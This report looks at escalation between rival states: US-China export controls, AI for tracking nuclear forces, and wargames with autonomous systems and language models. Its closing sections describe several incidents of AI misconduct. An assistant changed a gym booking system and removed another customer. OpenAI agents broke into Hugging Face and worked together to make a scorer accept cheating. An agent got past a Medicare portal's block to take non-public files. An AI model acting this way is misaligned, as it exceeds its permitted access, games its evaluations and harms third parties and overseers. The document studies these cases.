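The Affiliates Rule, or 50 percent rule, came next. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it on September 29, 2025, and published it the next day. Until then, exporters usually only had to check a buyer's name against a government list, so an unlisted subsidiary could buy what its listed parent could not. The new rule extended the parent's restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule combined their stakes, so it covered a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 20 percent by another. It also counted indirect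 ownership through chains of intermediate companies.

China announced rare-earth controls on October 9, greatly widening its April controls. It also added controls on some industrial diamonds and on lithium battery technology, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Trump threatened to impose the 100 percent tariff on November 1, according to the Greek site Reporter, citing CNBC.

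Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year and, in exchange, China would suspend its rare-earth restrictions, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Trump also halved a 20 percent tariff he had tied to the fentanyl trade. The White House announced the rule's suspension on November 1, and it took effect on November 10. China's commerce ministry called the suspension an important step in carrying out what negotiators had agreed in Kuala Lumpur, El Balad reported, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. China separately suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until November 27, 2026.

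China's retaliation got the American rule shelved within six weeks, but it may not have been purely retaliation. China surprised the White House with the controls shortly before the two presidents were due to meet, and the controls gave Xi a bargaining advantage. Officials probably had much of the text ready beforehand, since ten days is a short time to draft such a large set of measures. But the Chinese controls included their own 50 percent ownership test, which suggests that the American rule shaped at least part of the final text.

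### What happened when the suspensions expired

Both governments extended the suspensions at the last moment. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in late September 2026 that the truce would last two more months. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) gives the date as September 23, while Mondaq gives September 24. On November 9, the day before the Affiliates Rule was due to return, BIS published an extension through January 10, 2027. The same day, China extended its pause on the October 2025 controls to January 10. On November 24, it extended the separate suspension of the minerals ban to January 27.

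The extensions left the underlying measures in place. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS neither repealed nor revised the Affiliates Rule, and that the rule's restrictions will return automatically unless the bureau acts again. Mary Lovely of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said that China would have preferred a longer extension, but the Americans wanted to keep it on "a short leash" because they were anxious about deliveries of rare-earth magnets (Arab News' *US, China buy time with trade truce as pressure builds*).

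The United States also took another step on chips between the two Chinese extensions. On November 16, as Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to AI chips. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need a license for most shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi held talks.

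This was a large change for Chinese AI developers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. But BIS said its 2023 rule had already prohibited the practice. A government can tighten its policy by reinterpreting an old limit, while insisting that it has changed nothing.

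The rule also strained a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026). On November 17, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists" (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The United States let the rule take effect. Xi gave Trump a rare airport welcome, and the following week China extended its suspension of the minerals ban.

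On November 30, China announced limits on exports of humanoid robots, their components and software, citing national security, according to Martin in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*. The timing suggests the limits may have been a response to the chip rule, but the United States had also just announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. In either case, robots were a much narrower target than rare earths.

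### Which explanation fits

Researchers notice cases like these because somebody responded forcefully, so the cases cannot show how often small steps provoke a rival. They can also make an ordinary circumstance look like a trigger, because nobody checks how often the same circumstance came before a mild response. If a sudden widening of scope preceded one large retaliation, it would be less likely to be the trigger if it had also preceded fifty quiet outcomes than if it had preceded only two.

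Many American steps have not provoked a response like that of October 2025. China's commerce ministry listed some of them on December 1, 2026. It said that the US Federal Communications Commission alone had introduced more than 20 measures against China since the Busan meeting, and it also cited the new chip rule, sanctions on AI start-ups and proposed investment restrictions (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026)). China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reported that China had answered an earlier series of restrictions in August with tighter controls on drone exports, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and countermeasures against six American entities. China left its rare-earth controls suspended each time. The ministry chose which steps to list, so the list cannot show how often China retaliates.

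There is little evidence that bad timing explains a large response. The Affiliates Rule came a month before a summit and drew a severe response, while the 2026 chip rule came three days before one and drew a threat. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often takes or threatens such action before meeting Xi, so the timing was hardly unusual. A coming summit does seem to raise the value of anything a government can trade away in negotiations, which may have encouraged China to act in October 2025.

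Recognizing salami tactics is evidently not enough to make a government stop them by force. Both rivals clearly saw the small steps as part of a pattern. Markov described the American method in Ukraine almost exactly as a theorist of salami tactics would, and the Chinese ministry listed its grievances. Seeing a pattern should make a government fear further losses, which in Maass's model makes retaliation more attractive. But Russia saw the pattern for years and let most of the steps pass, and China's strongest controls were still suspended when the ministry published its list.

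The evidence on public humiliation is mixed. Ukraine's incursion into Kursk and its attack on Russian bombers embarrassed Putin publicly, but neither led to an extraordinary response. In October 2022, an explosion damaged the bridge between Russia and Crimea, a personal project of Putin's. Within two days Russia fired missiles at cities across Ukraine, and Putin called the attack retaliation. This is better evidence that humiliation can provoke a large response, but Russia went on bombing Ukraine's power stations for months, so the explosion may have affected the timing of the first attack more than the decision to bomb. The chip sequence contains little evidence either way.

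The United States may have underestimated China's stake in the Affiliates Rule. BIS presented the rule as a way to close a loophole, but to China it meant that American restrictions could apply to companies nobody had named. The White House's surprise fits this explanation, but it fits equally well if the administration understood the stake and underestimated China's ability to retaliate. In Ukraine, American officials seem to have made the opposite mistake and overestimated what Russia would fight over.

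A sudden widening of scope has more support as an explanation for large responses. The Affiliates Rule replaced a list of names with a general test, and the 2024 permission for deeper strikes removed one of the clearest limits on where Ukraine could use Western missiles. Each step preceded the strongest response in its sequence. But neither the invasion of Kursk, which also widened the war suddenly, nor the 2026 chip rule, which applied to data centers worldwide, brought a comparable response.

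The best-supported explanation is that the rival had found a new way to retaliate. China's export controls of April 2025 helped push Washington to back down in that year's trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). So by October, China had good reason to expect broader controls to work. Russia is a similar but weaker example. The Oreshnik missile gave it an option more striking than another ordinary missile and much less dangerous than a nuclear one. Before that, Russia had mostly issued warnings, because its other ways of punishing Western governments would have hurt Russia too much or been too risky.

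A government that has the means to retaliate may still choose not to. China could have reimposed its rare-earth controls in November 2026, but doing so would have risked the tariff relief and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule that it had won in a truce a year earlier. In Maass's terms, the truce had given China more to lose by retaliating. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argued that China should negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team and avoid a move that would end the truce (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

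China's restraint may therefore depend more on the truce than on the size of the American step. If the truce lapses in January 2027, the United States could double its planned 20 percent tariff, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The Affiliates Rule would also return unless BIS suspended it again. China would then have much less to lose by retaliating, and the chip rule it tolerated in November would still be in force.

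## AI that could expose or defend against nuclear forces

After Ukraine destroyed many Russian bombers, Russia still had nuclear missiles in silos, on trucks and aboard submarines, so nobody could attack it without risking nuclear retaliation. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike, depends on the weapons an attacker would miss. A modest improvement in finding or intercepting those weapons can therefore matter a great deal.

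Attackers know where missile silos are, and missiles have become accurate enough to threaten them. Nuclear powers therefore put many of their weapons on submarines, and Russia and China also use mobile launchers, large trucks that move missiles between hiding places. AI might help an attacker find these submarines and launchers, shoot down the missiles they launch, or disrupt the networks that warn of an attack and pass on orders.

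### One hundred launchers

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, each with one single-warhead missile. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each launcher, 10 survive on average. If better tracking raises the chance to 99 percent, only 1 survives on average. The same nine-point gain from 0 to 9 percent would leave 91.

A leader considering a first strike would also want to know the chance that nothing survives. If the attacker's success against one launcher doesn't affect its success against the others, that chance is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 percent. The attacker would probably still face at least one nuclear missile. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying everything, it would need a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each launcher.

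In practice, the same satellites and software would track all the launchers, so the errors would be correlated. Suppose one fault, such as a kind of camouflage the software has never seen, has a 1 percent chance of hiding all 100 launchers, and the attack otherwise destroys them all. The average number of survivors is still 1, but the chance of complete success is 99 percent. Correlated errors can therefore make an attack look more tempting. But the attacker cannot rehearse against the real launchers, so it has to guess how likely the fault is. If it guesses 1 percent, the true chance of facing all 100 missiles could still be 5 percent.

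Decoys help the defender more reliably. Suppose a defender with 100 real launchers adds 100 fake ones that the software cannot tell from the real ones, and the attacker has enough weapons for only 100 targets. On average, the attacker aims at 50 real launchers and leaves the other 50 untouched.

| Chance of destroying each launcher it attacks | Average survivors | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
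| 90 percent | 10 | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 99 percent | 1 | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent |
| 99 percent, with one shared fault | 1 | 99 percent |
| 99 percent, with 100 decoys | about 50 | almost zero |

A launcher can also move while a missile is on its way. At 40 kilometers an hour, it can travel almost 7 kilometers during a ten-minute flight, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometers. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) questions whether satellites passing every 24 minutes could follow launchers that are trying to hide, even with help from drones. If the last sighting was 24 minutes old when the missile took off, the area would grow to about 1,600 square kilometers. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but the attacker would still need many more warheads.

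### Finding trucks and submarines

For decades, governments have wanted to automate this search. In the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile launchers with bombers. Geist and Lohn describe the project in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), which also reports on workshops that their employer, RAND, held with nuclear and AI experts.

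Modern AI is better suited to the task. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so engineers have pictures they can use to train software to recognize them. The software could shrink the area an attacker would have to search and bombard.

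Better tracking software does not shorten a missile's flight time, however. In a RAND model that Geist and Lohn describe, destroying one launcher takes three large submarine-launched warheads after a ten-minute flight, even though each has a destructive radius measured in kilometers. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could destroy it. Conventional weapons might be enough if they were only a few minutes' flight away, which would make the threat more believable because the attacker would not have to start a nuclear war. A rival could not see the tracking software improve, but it would probably notice missiles being deployed near its borders.

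The sensors are also expensive. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT thesis, MacDonald simulated radar satellites tracking mobile launchers and found that the job would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. MacDonald concluded that cheap countermeasures would probably defeat the system anyway. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the interview, cited decoys and netting over roads as examples.

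Submarines are harder to find because radar barely penetrates seawater. Navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, from sensors that detect a steel hull's effect on the magnetic field, and from satellites that look for wakes. The difficulty is tracking every submarine continuously and at the same time. Finding most of them is not enough because, according to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

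The same technology may do more to protect submarines than to expose them. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that Russia and China keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, where ships, aircraft and mines can protect them. New sensors are also easier to install and maintain there than off a distant enemy's coast. American submarines rely instead on tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean. Stefanick expects all three fleets to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

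Cold War history is a reason for some caution about that forecast. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviets eventually adapted, but a fleet can be vulnerable for years before that happens.

### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defense has to detect a missile's launch, predict its path and hit it in less than 30 minutes for most land-based missiles flying between the United States and Russia or China. AI could speed up these calculations and help tell warheads from decoys. But it would need reliable data on the decoys, and a rival could hide them or stage misleading missile tests.

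A mediocre missile defense is much more threatening when it follows a first strike. If a defense stops 80 percent of missiles and 100 launchers fire one each, about 20 get through. If a first strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying each launcher before it fires, an average of 2 missiles get through, and the chance that none do is 13 percent. If the strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance that no missiles get through rises to 82 percent. A government that looks only at its defense might consider it harmless, while its rival worries about the defense combined with software that tracks launchers.

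Cost has usually favored the side firing the missiles, because an extra missile or decoy is cheaper than the interceptor needed to stop it. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks AI could reverse this. By the mid-2030s, he argues, a country with a large AI lead might develop and build military hardware for a tenth of today's cost. It could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in space and enough radar satellites to monitor the oceans and roads. Lower costs would answer much of MacDonald's objection about price, but the other side could still use nets and decoys.

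Pimpale's figures only partly support a tenfold saving. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to 70 percent of spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from materials, components and production. Pimpale expects these to become cheaper too, but gives less evidence for it. A rival facing a perfect missile shield could also deliver a nuclear device by other means, such as smuggling it in, as Ukraine did with drones in Russia.

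### Warning and command

In 1983 a Soviet computer system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors. Better software might have avoided the false alarm, and software that detected real launches sooner would give leaders more time to think.

No nuclear exchange has ever taken place, so engineers would have to train the software on simulated attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust such a system too much to question it. A rival could also try to fool the software. In Geist and Lohn's example, an attacker believes it has found a pattern of launches that the software will classify as safe, which makes it more willing to strike.

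AI could also help an attacker break into the networks that carry launch orders. Winter-Levy considers this one of the hardest possibilities to assess, because both the weaknesses and the defenses are secret. As in the launcher example, the attacker would have trouble rehearsing, since testing malware on a rival's real nuclear network could look like the start of a war. Even if the attacker cut the network, the rival might still retaliate. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister to be used if the government has been destroyed. Russia reportedly keeps a Soviet-era system, Perimetr, that can pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers if their leaders stop responding.

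### Fear of an unfinished system

A rival may react before tracking works. Geist and Lohn argue that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does, because neither side could be sure what it would do in a crisis. The United States wants to track the launchers of a minor nuclear power, they write, but Russia and China fear that the technology could mature into a threat to their own. Even if American officials sincerely intended to stop at North Korea, Chinese planners would have to prepare for the possibility that they won't. In terms of Maass's model, the rival loses little now but fears an enormous loss later.

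A threatened government can disperse its launchers, but launchers leaving their bases could look like preparations for an attack. It can build more, but this could require a huge expansion. A country that wanted 10 launchers to survive an attack that destroyed 99 percent of them would need 1,000 launchers instead of 100. The government can also plan to launch on warning, before any enemy warhead has landed, which protects the missiles but leaves little time to discover a false alarm.

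Geist and Lohn saw signs that fear of being tracked was changing Russia's nuclear forces before AI tracking existed. Russian leaders had once expected mobile missiles to keep their deterrent safe. As they grew anxious about American efforts to find the launchers, they returned to large missiles in silos. An attacker can easily locate silos, so these missiles might have to be launched during an attack to be of any use. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the less confident a country is that its forces would survive, the more likely it also is to take risks with AI in its own nuclear systems. An American improvement in tracking could therefore make Russian or Chinese warning systems more prone to accidents.

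### Better hiding and scarce data

Edward Geist has since made the more hopeful argument, summarized in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025), that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" that improves military deception and so helps nuclear deterrence to hold. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests, for example, that a defender could insert fake images into a satellite feed or send out underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. Russia and Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys that mimic the appearance, heat and radar signature of real equipment.

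AI experts at the RAND workshops raised a related objection. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could make retaliatory forces trackable. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI-generated fakes, disagreed because it thought most machine learning was inherently vulnerable to being fooled by fakes. Image-recognition software has improved greatly since 2017, but so has software for producing convincing fakes, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

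Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that AI will affect deterrence in only one direction. More accurate information about a rival's forces and intentions could prevent a war caused by misunderstanding. Autonomy and speed could make a threat of punishment more believable, but they could also make it harder to reassure a rival that it won't be punished if it holds back. The effect depends on what the AI does and how reliable its data are.

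The skeptics have the stronger case on whether a disarming strike would work, because an attacker has to find and destroy nearly all of the defender's nuclear forces at once, without a rehearsal, while the defender needs only a few to survive. The skeptics' arguments are less reliable for predicting how governments will behave. Doubt about a tracking system should make its owner hesitate to attack, but the defender also cannot be certain that its decoys are working. Geist himself writes, about a world dominated by deception, that "it is far from obvious what its consequences may be".

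### What governments have built and announced

In May 2025 President Trump presented plans for Golden Dome, a national missile defense network that would combine space-based sensors and several kinds of interceptor under one command system. Its stated targets include missiles from major powers and smaller states. In March 2026 the Pentagon raised its cost estimate by $10 billion to $185 billion, according to Edwards (2026), in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*.

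The United States has tested parts of Golden Dome but has not fielded the whole network. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported in August that the first large-scale tests concentrated on command software and new links between sensors and weapons. That month the program's leader warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress prioritized funding (Novelly (2026), in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In October an Army official confirmed that the service had "earmarked" an air defense unit for the project, according to Seck (2026), in *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape*. The target for an initial working network is the summer of 2028, according to the advocacy group AMAC's *Golden Dome Missile Shield Passes First Tests, Targets 2028 Launch*.

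Officials have said more about AI's future role than about what it does now. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, wants a shield that is "layered, integrated, and automated", and Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in its command system. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command told senators that the nuclear command network would use AI in a "tailored" way to help people make decisions. These statements are not evidence that the United States can use AI to track Russian or Chinese launchers, or that Golden Dome could stop a large attack.

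China and Russia did not wait for such evidence before objecting. On May 8, 2025, twelve days before Trump presented his plans, the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called the project "deeply destabilizing". It accused unnamed nuclear powers of preparing to strike first and then use missile defenses against "a radically weakened retaliatory strike", the same combination as in the example of the 100 launchers. But the two governments objected to precision missiles, space weapons and interceptors, and mentioned AI only when calling for more cooperation on its military uses.

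They repeated the criticism after a summit in May 2026, calling Golden Dome "a clear threat to strategic stability" (Wang, *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*). They also called Washington irresponsible for not working to replace a landmark nuclear treaty (The Standard, *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*). Both governments have an interest in portraying American defenses as aggressive, so the statements may exaggerate their fear. However, private assessments also seem to suggest that the fear is real. Participants in a workshop summarized by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, thought Russia and China still judged themselves vulnerable to an American nuclear first strike.

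China describes its own program in general terms. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office said the country was improving its early warning, command systems and rapid response, as well as its missiles' ability to survive an attack and penetrate defenses. It also listed missile defense and military AI among the developments changing the balance between offense and defense. China says it keeps its arsenal at the minimum it needs and will never use nuclear weapons first.

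China's nuclear buildup began before Golden Dome. Independent analysts identified a large expansion of Chinese nuclear forces in 2021, as the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes, four years before Trump presented his plans for the project. But Golden Dome may give China a reason to build more, or to keep more missiles ready to launch on warning.

Russia's most unusual response also predates Golden Dome. In 2015 Russian television showed a design for a nuclear-powered underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean and steer itself around American defenses. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably meant it as a last means of retaliation, although Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon. The Modern War Institute says that Poseidon is still under development and that Russia is the only country to have expressed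 willingness to deploy a fully autonomous nuclear weapon.

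## When software takes or interprets the next step

To stay just below a rival's red line, a government must control each of its moves, and the rival must read them correctly. Automation can interfere with both. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, distinguishes accidental escalation, which follows from an event nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which a government does what it meant to do without realizing that the other side will see it as escalation. An autonomous patrol boat would cause accidental escalation if a fault sent it into a rival's harbor, and inadvertent escalation if it stopped outside the harbor as ordered but the rival took this for the start of a blockade.

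### Errors, settings and speed

A long series of small steps creates many chances for error. If each of the twenty-four patrol boats meets one of the rival's vessels every day, the fleet has 8,760 meetings a year. If the software has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something seriously provocative at each meeting, the chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 58 percent. Human captains also make mistakes, but usually one at a time, whereas a faulty update could affect all twenty-four boats on the same night. A rival that saw them turn toward its coast together would have good reason to think someone had ordered it.

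Software can also pursue its assigned goal in ways its owner never approved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, described an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for a user. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. An autonomous boat ordered to keep a fishing ground clear might also use methods its owner would not want.

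Even when a weapon's software works, a rival may not know how it is set. Sacks imagines a blockade of uncrewed ships programmed to fire on any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. If the ships will reliably fire and the approaching navy knows it, the blockade acts as a tripwire, which Sacks considers the most stable arrangement. But the approaching captain can't see how the ships are programmed. They might be waiting for human permission, or their software might be unreliable, and the defender has a motive to announce that they are fully automatic either way. A captain who disbelieves a true announcement and keeps going will be fired on, even if neither government wanted that. Showing the rival the code might prove the announcement true, but it could also help the rival defeat the ships.

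Software can act so quickly that nobody has time to catch a mistake. In 1948 officials in Washington had time to veto the armed convoy to Berlin, but two automated defenses could exchange fire several times before an officer on either side had read the first report. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation points out that the risk depends on what the system does. Missile defenses and programs that counter cyberattacks have to react at machine speed, while planning software and drones that circle in search of a target usually leave time for a person to step in.

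### One destroyer outside one port

RAND explored these problems in an early wargame, published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The game set China against the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where their militaries used large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives a move-by-move account.

China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. The carrier was not modern enough to depend on Laoshi, so the attack had little effect. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defenses set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

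China next followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side was baffled, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their autonomous aircraft. The allies judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleet. The fleet withdrew with damage and casualties, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

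For Japan and the United States, people made most of the decisions, and most of the forces at risk were machines. China left many decisions to AI but put more of its people at risk. RAND judged the allied approach less likely to lead to escalation because people could intervene and the first losses were machines. But it kept the allies reacting while China chose when to escalate.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. The sequence of moves supports the point about signals better than the point about speed. The Americans could not work out the destroyer's purpose, and the submarine was sunk after the allies had considered China's behavior and decided it was intolerable. China may have thought uncrewed targets were safe to attack,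 as the drone shootdown experiments would suggest. If so, it was wrong, perhaps because those aircraft were trying to break a blockade of Japan.

Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. The Senkaku exercise shows how weak that signal is, because China's inaction does not show whether it noticed the setting, let alone whether it was impressed.

RAND called the study exploratory. Different players might have stopped after the failed blockade, and the AI that ordered it was imaginary.

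### When the rival's AI is unknown

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a more controlled test in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games with 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power.

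The organizers randomly split the players into two groups. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple used AI but not how much or where. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the organizers had scripted to become more aggressive in each of three rounds.

The two groups behaved similarly. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, and both groups applied about the same overall pressure through similar mixes of diplomacy, economic measures and military moves. In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at Orange's bases, killing as many as 20 of Orange's personnel and four of Green's advisers. The groups still did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's forces they wanted to hit or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

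The two groups diverged in the third round, after Purple had attacked airfields, ports, satellites and early-warning radars with conventional weapons. Players who knew about Purple's AI favored limited strikes. Those who didn't chose a stronger conventional response, arguing that they had to escalate in order to de-escalate. There was a hint of this in the first round, when the informed group chose ten of the mildest moves and the uninformed group chose four. The uninformed group chose more of the middling moves, 23 to 14.

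These results are evidence against the fear that people will escalate simply because a rival has AI. CSIS also argues that the software itself may raise fewer false alarms than people expect. Wars are rare in the data it learns from, so it should usually classify an unusual deployment as something more common than the start of a war. The same tendency could also make it slow to recognize a real attack.

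The experiment did not test whether automated systems overreact, because people made all of Green's decisions and a script determined Purple's. With only 29 players, it could also have missed a moderate effect. The one significant difference could be a false positive. CSIS reports about six comparisons between the groups, and six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. CSIS wants larger games with more levels of AI capability and more players from outside the United States.

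Some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with outdated information and make their bad advice worse. The American cyberattack on the carrier in RAND's game carried the same risk. A government that disrupts a rival's network to slow a crisis may make the rival's next move harder to predict.

### Language models as national leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and they played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

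The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so Gemini's 7 percent represents a single war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The available moves included eight concessions, but no model chose one, even when it was losing badly.

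Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one and told only that model, so its opponent saw just the escalated action. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games, and accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen to stop short of total war, but it had already escalated so far that a single accident could start one. In one of these games, it had ordered several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited", and the accident turned them into a full strategic attack. Models sometimes also tried to take advantage of accidents. After one, Gemini planned to use its new reputation for recklessness to hold the territory it had gained.

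GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six open-ended games. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

Models look much more restrained when they answer single questions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight American and Chinese models to 151 scenarios, about half of which concerned escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons more than 1.9 percent of the time.

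Part of the gap between the two studies arises because one rate is per turn and the other is per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 1.9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in 26 percent of such games. Payne's models did so in 64 to 86 percent of games, so something else must have contributed, probably opponents that kept escalating and rules that rewarded winning.

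Neither study forecasts what governments would do. Payne used fictional countries, described one leader as inclined to take risks, and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. The models' answers also depend heavily on how researchers ask. When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation question to a model five times, shuffling the order of the options, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

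This inconsistency would be a problem for a government trying to stay below a red line. Most nuclear powers have said that people will remain in control of nuclear use, but those people may ask a model for advice. An official who asks once may never learn that asking again would have produced a different answer.

In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of Congress have already practiced for a crisis over Taiwan against an AI agent playing Beijing. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. If an agent like this escalates more readily than Beijing would, the people who train against it may learn to expect attacks that Beijing wouldn't launch.

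### Agents that entered systems on their own

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs and using websites. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, but Hugging Face was not supposed to be a target.

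Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents, each in its own closed test environment, had used an unauthorized message board. Greenblatt writes that the agents spent days working together on ways to make the scoring program accept cheating. People quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI did not notice the break-in until well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted.

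In a less dramatic case a few weeks earlier, on June 19 Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. A statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, blocked its access to certain information. The agent got around the block and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

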